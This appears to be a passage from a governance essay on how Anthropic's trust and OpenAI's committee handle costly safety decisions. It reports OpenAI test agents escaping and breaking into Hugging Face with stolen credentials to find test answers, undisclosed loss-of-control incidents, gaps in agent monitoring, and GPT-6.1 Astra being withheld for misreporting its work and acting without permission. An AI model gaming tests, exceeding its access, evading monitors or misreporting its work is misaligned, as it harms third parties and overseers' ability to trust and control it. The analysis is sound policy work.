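The directors the trust elects are not trustees, and they have the ordinary PBC duty to balance shareholders' money against other interests. These include Anthropic's public purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A director can therefore consider the cost of a delay, even if the trustee who voted for that director would not.

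### Whether the trust controls the board

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported that the trust directly elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and that shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. Ortutay wrote that the founders will probably control the committee. NPR included this seventh seat when it reported that the trust can appoint four directors.

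The trust therefore formally has four seats but can freely choose only three of the directors. The founders also choose three, and the seventh must be acceptable to both sides. The founders cannot appoint an ally to that seat on their own, because the trust must nominate the candidate. But the trust cannot remove the seventh director for siding with management unless the committee agrees.

If the two sides could not agree on anyone, the seat would stay empty, which might suit the founders. The pseudonymous writer loops explained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the trust's four seats was vacant just before the listing. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. If the board split evenly, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote. So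 although the trust was entitled to fill a majority of the seats, its directors could lose every vote against the other three until it filled the last one.

Even if the trustees had chosen a majority of the directors, they could not make the board's decisions themselves. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority. This could take too long if a release was a week away.

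### How founders and shareholders can dissolve the trust

According to NPR, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. If the founders' 50.1% counted toward that majority, their unanimous approval would already meet the second condition. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which suggests that the founders need other people's votes too.

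The employees' Class E shares may matter here because employees could use their votes either to help the founders remove the trust or to stop them. Anthropic wrote only that the shares carry votes on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company planned to let employees break ties on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes the shares as carrying votes on specified protections. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to influence their board, whereas Anthropic's employees also have some formal votes.

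The requirement for all seven founders to agree is a real safeguard, but a weaker one than if they decided independently. If each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, all seven would agree only 48% of the time, and if each had a 50% chance, less than 1% of the time. But people who have run a company together for years read the same reports and gain or lose together, so their decisions are not independent, and a dispute with the trustees might unite them.

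Earlier versions of the structure gave this power to investors. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes Anthropic's description of "failsafe" provisions, under which sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, but pointed out that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Under the new rule, outside investors cannot do this without the founders. Any single founder can now save the trust, which is an improvement if at least one would put safety before money in a crisis.

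A way to dissolve the trust has a legitimate use. Trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue a private cause at the company's expense, and nobody outside the trust could otherwise remove them. But founders may also be tempted to use it against trustees who are doing their job. Even if founders never use it, trustees may avoid a confrontation they expect to lose.

### What the founders, staff and suppliers own

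Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders' stakes of more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is about $17 million. Some employees will have far more than others, but even the lower average would make many of them superstakeholders. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of this wealth was still in shares at the end of that day.

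Suppose a delayed release makes the share price fall by 5%. A founder with $20 billion in shares loses $1 billion on paper, and the average employee loses between $0.9 million and $2.2 million. A fall of this size is plausible. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered poor for the company. Prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% on the news, even though traders already knew about its recent difficulties.

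If money were all that mattered, a founder and a junior employee would accept the same risk to the company. If a two-month delay lowers the value of the shares by 5% and removes the danger, while an immediate release has a chance r of destroying the company, a shareholder does better on average from the release whenever r is below 5%. Owning more shares increases the expected loss from either choice in the same proportion, so it gives someone a stronger motive to fight for the release but does not change the risk at which they would want it.

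This calculation treats the 5% as a permanent loss. If the model goes on sale two months later and the share price recovers, only people who sold in the meantime are worse off. Long-term owners therefore have less reason to object to a delay than people who plan to sell soon.

Great wealth might also make people care less about money. An employee with $44 million is still rich after losing $2.2 million, and can afford to resign in protest. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, expects the opposite. She told NPR that so many new multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

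Anthropic's suppliers are superstakeholders too. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the time of the listing, and five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. One of the five, Broadcom, bought about $1 billion of shares and has offered to lend Anthropic money to help pay for the equipment Broadcom supplies.

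None of these shares carries a general vote. But the suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The company also buys from several suppliers, so perhaps none has the power over it that Microsoft once had over OpenAI.

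The larger problem may be Anthropic's bills. The company has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. The $70.7 billion due within a year comes to nearly $6 billion a month, which Anthropic has to pay whether or not it has a new model to sell. These payments would make a long delay expensive even if suppliers had no vote in the company's decisions.

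### A disputed release

Roberto Tallarita's example of choosing between releasing a model and waiting a couple of months for more tests can also show how these powers would work together. Suppose the trustees want to wait, while the founders and most of the staff want to release.

The trustees cannot order the delay, so they take their concerns to the directors. Three directors, whom the trustees chose on their own, vote to wait. Three others, whom the founders chose, vote to release, so the seventh director decides. If the seventh also votes to release, the model goes on sale, and the trust cannot remove that director without the committee's consent.

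If the seventh director votes to wait and the share price falls, Tallarita expects investors to start pressuring the company. The founders could accept the decision, but Tallarita told NPR that they and the employees could also "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". They would need all seven founders and enough of the other votes, which the staff would have a financial reason to provide. The release would then go ahead through a legal procedure.

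This resembles what happened at OpenAI, but the legal position is different. OpenAI's staff had no right to remove the directors and had to threaten to leave. Anthropic's founders and shareholders have a legal way to remove the trust, so they could win without destroying the company. That makes a ruinous confrontation less likely, but it also gives them one less reason to hesitate.

The scenario assumes that the founders and staff both want the release, but many of them might side with the trustees, especially if they had seen the test results. A single founder who sided with the trustees could stop the others from dissolving the trust. The structure may work well when the founders are divided, though it may work badly if they are united and wrong.

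### Anthropic's answer

NPR reported that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and that people could control them, regardless of commercial or political pressure. He argued that the listing had strengthened the company's resolve by making it financially stronger.

The financial part of this argument is well supported. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion of the money it raised, which would cover its commitments for about 20 months at the current rate, even with no other income. Mowshowitz read the earlier filing as showing that it already had $131 billion on hand. Public shareholders also cannot outvote the founders. A chief executive at an ordinary company might be fired after a long fall in the share price, but Amodei is much better protected, so he can keep his promise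 with less risk to his job.

This doesn't settle whether he would want to keep the promise, which also leaves Anthropic to judge when it is confident enough. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow the development of the most capable AI on its own, because it thinks the whole industry has to slow down. That is compatible with the promise if Anthropic means that it will test its own models properly but not fall far behind its rivals, though the two would conflict if proper testing took a year.

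Lichtenberg reports that each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. A founder with $20 billion in shares would keep $4 billion, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost the founder $200 million and the future recipients $800 million. The pledge greatly reduces the founders' personal financial motive. But a founder who cares about the recipients may still want the price to rise, and may find it easier to justify a risky release to help malaria patients than for personal gain.

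Anthropic has given its own Public Benefit Fund a similar interest in the share price. The fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The shares carry no general votes, so the fund cannot use them to push for profit. But if delaying a release lowered the share price by 5%, the fund would have about $3.5 billion less for good causes, and supporters of the release could use this as an argument against the delay.

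The founders could weaken this motive by soon selling the shares they have pledged and putting the money into something unrelated to AI. Their Class F share would still give them 50.1% of the general vote. Ordinary investors dislike giving control to people who own little of a company, because such people lose little when it does badly. But anyone who thinks profit corrupts decisions about AGI has reason to welcome the sale, because it would bring the founders' financial position closer to the trustees'.

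Another argument is that listing makes the company more open. Gadinis told Ortutay that investors will ask many questions, and that companies answer partly because the law requires it and partly to win investors' trust. He thinks this incentive could be as powerful as the rest of Anthropic's structure. The prospectus is some evidence that listing increases openness. In early October, loops could still only presume that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust, because the trust agreement was not public. By the time of the listing, newspapers could report who had to agree to dissolve it.

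Investors mostly ask about dangers to their own money. If a model had a small chance of causing harm far greater than the company could pay for, most of that harm would not affect the value of the shares, so investors would have little financial reason to ask about it. Regular financial reports also draw attention to a delayed release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Openness would help most if Anthropic published the test results that outsiders need to judge a release, along with the revenue it expects to lose by waiting.

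### Who can enforce the public purpose

Suppose Anthropic's directors ignore their testers and release a dangerous model, which injures people who never used it. These people could sue for their injuries, but they could not sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. Only shareholders can do that, and they may have profited from the release.

A shareholder who sued would probably lose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that Delaware courts defer to PBC directors on how they balance money against other interests, just as they defer to ordinary business decisions. Very little public litigation has concerned such purposes, so nobody knows how badly directors would have to behave before a court stepped in.

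The purpose is vague enough to justify many decisions. A director could say that an early release benefits humanity by speeding up medical research, or that a delay does so by preventing an accident. Kreps told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley really think they are working for the good of humanity, and that someone surrounded by others who agree might not even ask how to measure the public benefit.

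The trust also has an enforcement problem. Normally the people a trust is meant to benefit can sue the trustees. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves an aim and so has no beneficiaries who could sue. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company can sue, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift* calls this arrangement curious. Shareholders who might sue trustees for costing the company money are unlikely to sue them for letting it make money dangerously.

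The public can more easily hold OpenAI's nonprofit to account because state attorneys general can act against it, as they did when they attached conditions to its restructuring. An attorney general may be too busy or too cautious to intervene, but does not need to own shares in the company to do so.

PBC status gives directors little extra freedom to delay a model, since courts already protect directors of ordinary companies who make such choices carefully. It matters more when someone offers to buy the company. Gadinis uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have violated the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he would run Twitter badly for the public. Directors of a PBC could have considered the public's interests too.

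The PBC form therefore helps most when directors already want to be careful. In Hart and Zingales's example, the directors could legally refuse the bidder's extra $10 per share, but the form does not require them to, and in most PBCs shareholders could later replace directors who refused. No one has seen how the form works at a company of Anthropic's size, since the listed PBCs that Ortutay names, such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker, are much smaller.

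Now that Anthropic is listed, a charity or pension fund that worries about AI can buy its shares on the open market. If it holds enough to qualify, it could sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose, for example by releasing a dangerous model. It would still have to overcome the courts' deference to directors, but it could make the company explain its decision in court.

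## What AI companies did when caution cost money

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted their unusual structures to handle decisions in which the careful choice costs money. The table lists six such decisions since 2023, with the reason the company gave for each and another explanation that also fits what it did.

| Decision | What caution would cost | What the company did | Its reason | Another explanation |
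|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to its alignment team, 2023 | A fifth of its computing power | Reportedly never delivered it | Safety work would continue across the company | Products needed the chips |
| Anthropic's pledge to stop training dangerous models | Its place among the leaders | Dropped the pledge | Less careful rivals would carry on | Falling behind would cost it customers |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Pentagon business | Kept the limits | It opposes some military uses of its models | The refusal is good publicity |
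| OpenAI's monitoring of its tests before July 2026 | About 20% more computing power | Left some tests unmonitored | It concentrated on the work it thought riskiest | It saved money and time |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | Weeks of delay | Paused | Safeguards had to catch up | It had to repair its systems anyway |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A more capable product | Cancelled the release | The model was too deceptive | A dishonest product loses customers |

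### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, it promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI could otherwise have used that computing power to train new products or serve customers.

Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that the team had never received its promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's work into its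 wider research.

The wording of the promise made a breach hard to prove. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in mid-2023, so if its computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. OpenAI also set no yearly amounts, and could have said that most of the chips would come later. But it disbanded the team, which therefore could not have used chips that came later.

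Money may not be the whole explanation. Sutskever lost his board seat after helping to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, so the team lost its most powerful supporter four months after the announcement.

### Anthropic's pledge to stop training

Anthropic once pledged to stop training if its models became too dangerous. The pledge would have required no sacrifice until then, but acting on it could have lost the company its position in the industry. Anthropic gave up the pledge partly because it thought that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

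Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that fails. A month before Anthropic filed it, Amodei had written that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

Anthropic's public position on slowing down also changed quickly. In mid-August it insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue at full speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown across the whole industry, which he argued would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

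A company that cared only about profit might take this position, since it would not lose customers in a slowdown that binds everyone. A company that cared only about safety might take the same position if it believed careless rivals would overtake it. The two would behave differently if they had a long lead. A company a year ahead could pause for two months without being overtaken, so it would have no safety reason to refuse.

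OpenAI's caution is conditional too. Its option to relax its protections if a rival's are weaker drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

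The Pentagon had announced a contract with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which made the contract worth little more than one day's sales, although the company was much smaller when the dispute began. The designation could cost Anthropic more than losing the contract, because military contractors may have to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

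In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

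Of the six decisions, this is the best evidence that a company will accept a loss for a principle, because Anthropic kept its limits after the government began punishing it for them. The refusal may also have won customers and helped Anthropic recruit researchers who dislike military work. But a company interested only in publicity would have had good reason to settle once the designation threatened its other business.

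The government also has a serious argument, similar to Milton Friedman's, that the elected officials who command the military should decide which weapons the country may have, not Anthropic. The dispute is also about misuse by a customer, not misaligned AI. A company might refuse one customer on principle but still be unwilling to withhold its best model from all customers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

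In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested on how well they could exploit security flaws escaped and broke into Hugging Face. They were working as agents, using software tools with little human direction. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that they reached Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

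Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the state's complaint and Hugging Face, reports that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the attack, thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026).

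OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its agent monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, including the training of its most capable models, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. METR later reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, when METR's tests began. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different systems.

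OpenAI estimates that full monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power of the work it covers, so a test that used $10 million of computing power would cost about $12 million with monitoring. OpenAI saved money by monitoring less, but that may not have been its reason. It may have misjudged which tests were dangerous, though people are more likely to make that mistake when it saves them money.

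OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards on the products the company was selling in July would probably have prevented the break-in. This gives the commercial explanation some support, because OpenAI had strong enough protections but used them where customers would notice a failure. Testers cannot measure how well a model hacks while safeguards make it refuse to. That could be an innocent reason why the agents were free to attack, but it does not explain why OpenAI took a week to notice.

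### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

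OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) supports the first point, saying that Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes. So do the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, which recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ranking the companies by these counts would require knowing how often the institute tested each model.

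Amodei described the incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, as less severe than the one at Hugging Face. Even if every company sometimes loses control of its agents, that would not disprove the charge that OpenAI hid how often it happened. The court has not yet ruled on that charge.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation of its Unfair Competition Law from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's business and its nonprofit foundation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it instead counted each misled customer as a violation, and there were one million, they would owe $5 billion.

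Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the practices. In principle this would remove the financial reason to take such risks, but the court would have to work out how much OpenAI had gained by, for example, leaving a test unmonitored.

### OpenAI's slowdown

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A spokesperson told Fortune that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, would be some weeks late.

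OpenAI also had evidence that Astra was unusually dangerous. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It later concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI then tested whether Astra would behave as the Hugging Face agents had. Testers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, attacked these systems in 56% of tests when it had no safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, but they suggest that customers got a better-behaved model for their wait.

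The pause also made commercial sense. The agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and a company that keeps its most valuable secrets on its computers would want to repair those systems before continuing. A manufacturer would stop a production line after a serious accident for the same reason.

Many employees wanted their company to slow down. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The signers were a much smaller share of the staff than those who backed Altman in 2023, but the petition suggests that employees with equity do not always put profit first, especially after they have seen what can go wrong.

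### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the model it had just launched. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the launch had been days or weeks away. The new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

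OpenAI gave up the income from a finished product while preparing to sell shares to the public. But customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, and according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI lost perhaps a month or two of whatever extra sales the better model would have brought.

OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that cannot meet existing demand loses less by withholding a new product. The shortage followed Astra's launch, so it cannot explain the pause in August, but it may have made the September decision easier.

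Businesses also have little use for an agent that lies about its work, which may be the main reason to doubt that the decision was a sacrifice. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

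The decision to cancel the release is stronger evidence that OpenAI puts safety first if a company interested only in profit would have been unlikely to make it. Suppose someone thinks OpenAI is equally likely to put safety or profit first, and that a safety-first company would cancel such a release 90% of the time. If a profit-first company would cancel 60% of the time, to avoid losing customers, the cancellation raises the probability that OpenAI puts safety first from 50% to only 60%. If a profit-first company would cancel only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 90%.

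It is also unclear how far OpenAI's insulated committee was responsible. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects them, and the board's safety committee oversees these decisions. If OpenAI followed this procedure, managers with commercial responsibilities cancelled the release, and Zico Kolter's committee did not need to use its power to halt it. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who welcomed the decision, told the Science Media Centre that outsiders need a way to learn how companies make such choices, and that the choices should not depend only on a voluntary process.

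### The dismissed researchers

Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the beginning of October, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

OpenAI called the three researchers' alleged mishandling of sensitive information a "breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to the Associated Press. An AI company has good reasons to restrict what its staff share. Careless developers can use leaked research, and an employee who decides alone what to share with outsiders is hard to supervise, even when the cause is good.

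ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers deny any misconduct and accuse OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that they had followed the norms of the time, under which OpenAI encouraged staff to consult independent safety organisations, and that they were not the source of a leak to the press. Korbak told the Associated Press that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

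The timing fits both accounts. California served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and news of the dismissals came out the next day. A company under investigation has a financial reason to control what its staff tell outsiders and a legal reason to enforce its confidentiality rules strictly. An outsider can't judge between the accounts without knowing what the researchers shared, what the written rules were at the time, and whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from others, and none of this is public.

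The dismissals could reduce caution even if OpenAI's account is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the people they used to work with no longer knew what was allowed. An employee who is unsure whether calling an outside evaluator is grounds for dismissal may not call, and employees who own shares could lose a lot by guessing wrong.

### Whether structure predicted conduct

OpenAI's governance structure has not clearly made it more careful than Anthropic, even though its safety committee can halt a release and Anthropic's trustees cannot. OpenAI did cancel a nearly finished product, but it was also responsible for the most serious known loss of control over AI agents.

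One reason may be that the committee's special power applies to releases. The Hugging Face agents did their damage during a test, before there was a release to halt. A safeguard that applies only to releases protects the public less as models become able to cause harm during testing. California has sued the nonprofit foundation along with the business, so a court may consider whether the foundation should have done more.

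OpenAI's behaviour also changed while its structure stayed the same. After its October 2025 restructuring, it left some tests unmonitored until July 2026. Then, within about ten weeks of disclosing the break-in, it paused training, delayed one model and cancelled another. The accident and the scrutiny that followed explain this change better than the structure does. Anthropic's structure likewise did not stop it from dropping one commitment while defending another.

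The structures may still have affected how the companies responded. A company without OpenAI's committee might have resumed training sooner or released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning. These cases aren't enough to tell, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is an ordinary company. Meta is an ordinary company and its agents also escaped, but that doesn't show whether Meta would give up as much money to prevent another escape.

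Some caution came from the US government rather than the companies. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners it had approved, the first request of its kind, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The same month it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

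Outsiders also see a biased sample of companies' decisions. If California's figures are right, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents. A company has no reason to announce that it released a model its testers wanted to hold back, and it may not announce a delay that would worry investors. A company that reports its accidents can look more reckless than one that hides them.

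OpenAI was also still private when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision doesn't show what a listed company would do. Altman said in September that OpenAI had delayed its plans to go public, NPR reported.

The most useful evidence may be in OpenAI's files. Kolter's committee, which has a duty to the mission, made two formal requests for delay. If OpenAI published the test results behind those requests, the revenue it expected to lose, and what its managers had planned to do, outsiders could see whether the committee changed a decision that the company would otherwise have made for money.

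## Other corrupting motives, and checks from outside the company

A director who owns no shares can still make a corrupted decision. Dennis Thompson thought money was only one of the secondary interests that could distort professional judgment. Critics of insulating directors from profit object that power, prestige, ideology, loyalty and deadlines would still influence them.

### The founders' quarrel over control

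OpenAI's founders fell out over power in 2017, when the organisation was still a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell. They had concluded that they needed far more money than donors would give, and were discussing whether to create a for-profit company. Elon Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive.

On 20 September 2017, in an exchange made public during Musk's lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He warned that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but Sutskever wrote that the negotiations had shown "absolute control is extremely important to you". The founders already worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and Sutskever saw no sense in a structure that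 would let Musk do the same. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and how it connected with his political goals. Musk answered that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying.

The quarrel was partly about shares, but barring directors from owning them would not have settled it, because someone who controlled AGI could have enormous power without selling anything. Fear of a rival can also drive a race even when no one stands to profit, as the 2013 race model showed.

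Insulating a board from shareholders might even make a struggle for power more dangerous, because shareholders could not remove a person who came to dominate the board.

### Belief in the mission

People can also take risks because they believe their company has to lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a reason for Anthropic to stay ahead that does not depend on profit. When researchers join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. A leading company can influence its rivals more, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

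Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as better safety. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff, partly because Amodei concedes that the method still works to some extent for a company not in the lead.

A trustee who owned no shares but accepted Amodei's argument would still have a sincere reason to approve a risky release that kept Anthropic ahead. The argument may be right, but anyone inside the company would find it hard to separate from the ordinary wish to win. Ideology can also make people too cautious. A director convinced that every powerful model is a step toward extinction might hold back a safe one that would have helped researchers find new medicines.

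Loyalty needs no money either, as the experiment with law students showed.

### A deadline at NASA

The American space agency, NASA, has no shareholders, but schedule pressure contributed to the loss of its space shuttle Columbia. During the launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

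In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had been working toward a fixed date. The agency had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. After large cost overruns, it needed to win back the confidence of the White House and Congress. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the deadline.

Foam had also struck a shuttle in October 2002. NASA launched two more shuttles, the second being Columbia, before engineers had finished studying the cause. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of its wing, without success. The manager who led the mission team was also due to help prepare a later launch, which NASA would have had to postpone if the foam proved dangerous. The investigators found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had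 to prove it was safe.

The testing team in the earlier launch example similarly reversed the burden of proof when it looked for a fault in the simulation instead of assuming that the model might be avoiding supervision. A nonprofit developer that had promised a government a model by a certain date could make the same mistake.

Besides the deadline, the investigators blamed years of tight budgets and a habit of treating foam strikes as routine because earlier shuttles had survived them. So money mattered at NASA too, although no manager was going to get rich from an early launch.

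The Columbia investigators recommended another form of insulation, an independent engineering authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The accident is therefore a reason to insulate decisions from more than profit, rather than to give up on insulation. An AI company that followed this advice would give release decisions to people who had no launch date to meet and owned no shares in the company.

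Removing the profit motive might still do harm if it were holding another motive back. For example, investors may refuse to pay for a model whose only purpose is to beat a rival, while a rich founder might pay for it out of vanity. But in a frontier AI company, money, prestige and the wish to win usually all favour an early release, so removing one of them should reduce the pressure to release early, even if plenty remains.

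### Answering to someone other than investors

Besides asking for profit, investors question executives who waste money or hide bad news, and sometimes remove them. People who aren't accountable to investors may not be accountable to anyone. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and in 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed a chief executive without giving the public an example of what he had done.

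The reply is that decision-makers can answer to courts, regulators or the public instead. The Federal Reserve, which Anthropic trustee Ben Bernanke used to head, is built this way. Its governors can serve 14-year terms, which makes it harder for politicians to hurry them, but they publish their decisions and the chair testifies to Congress twice a year. Judges have no financial stake in their cases, and they explain their rulings in writing so that a higher court can correct them.

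OpenAI's foundation fits this model better than Anthropic's trust does, because attorneys general can act against the foundation. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing the trustees' reasons whenever they replace a director or object to a release.

A safety committee could halt a release immediately and give a regulator its reasons within a month, so the committee could act quickly but not in permanent secrecy. However, a regulator can judge those reasons only if it knows what the company's tests found.

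### Proposals for outside checks

Several proposals would give outsiders that information or let them limit what companies do with it. Each addresses a different part of the problem.

| Check | Main problem it addresses | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators working inside companies | Biased judgment and hidden test results | Anthropic has started alone |
| Agreed limits on pace | Competition | Waiting for rivals and governments |
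| Laws that require tests and let the government block models | Harm to outsiders, who have no vote | Waiting for Congress |
| Government access before release | Reliance on the company's own tests | In use, officially voluntary |
| Public or nonprofit ownership | Shareholders' claim on the gains | Partly in place at OpenAI |

### Evaluators with a desk in the company

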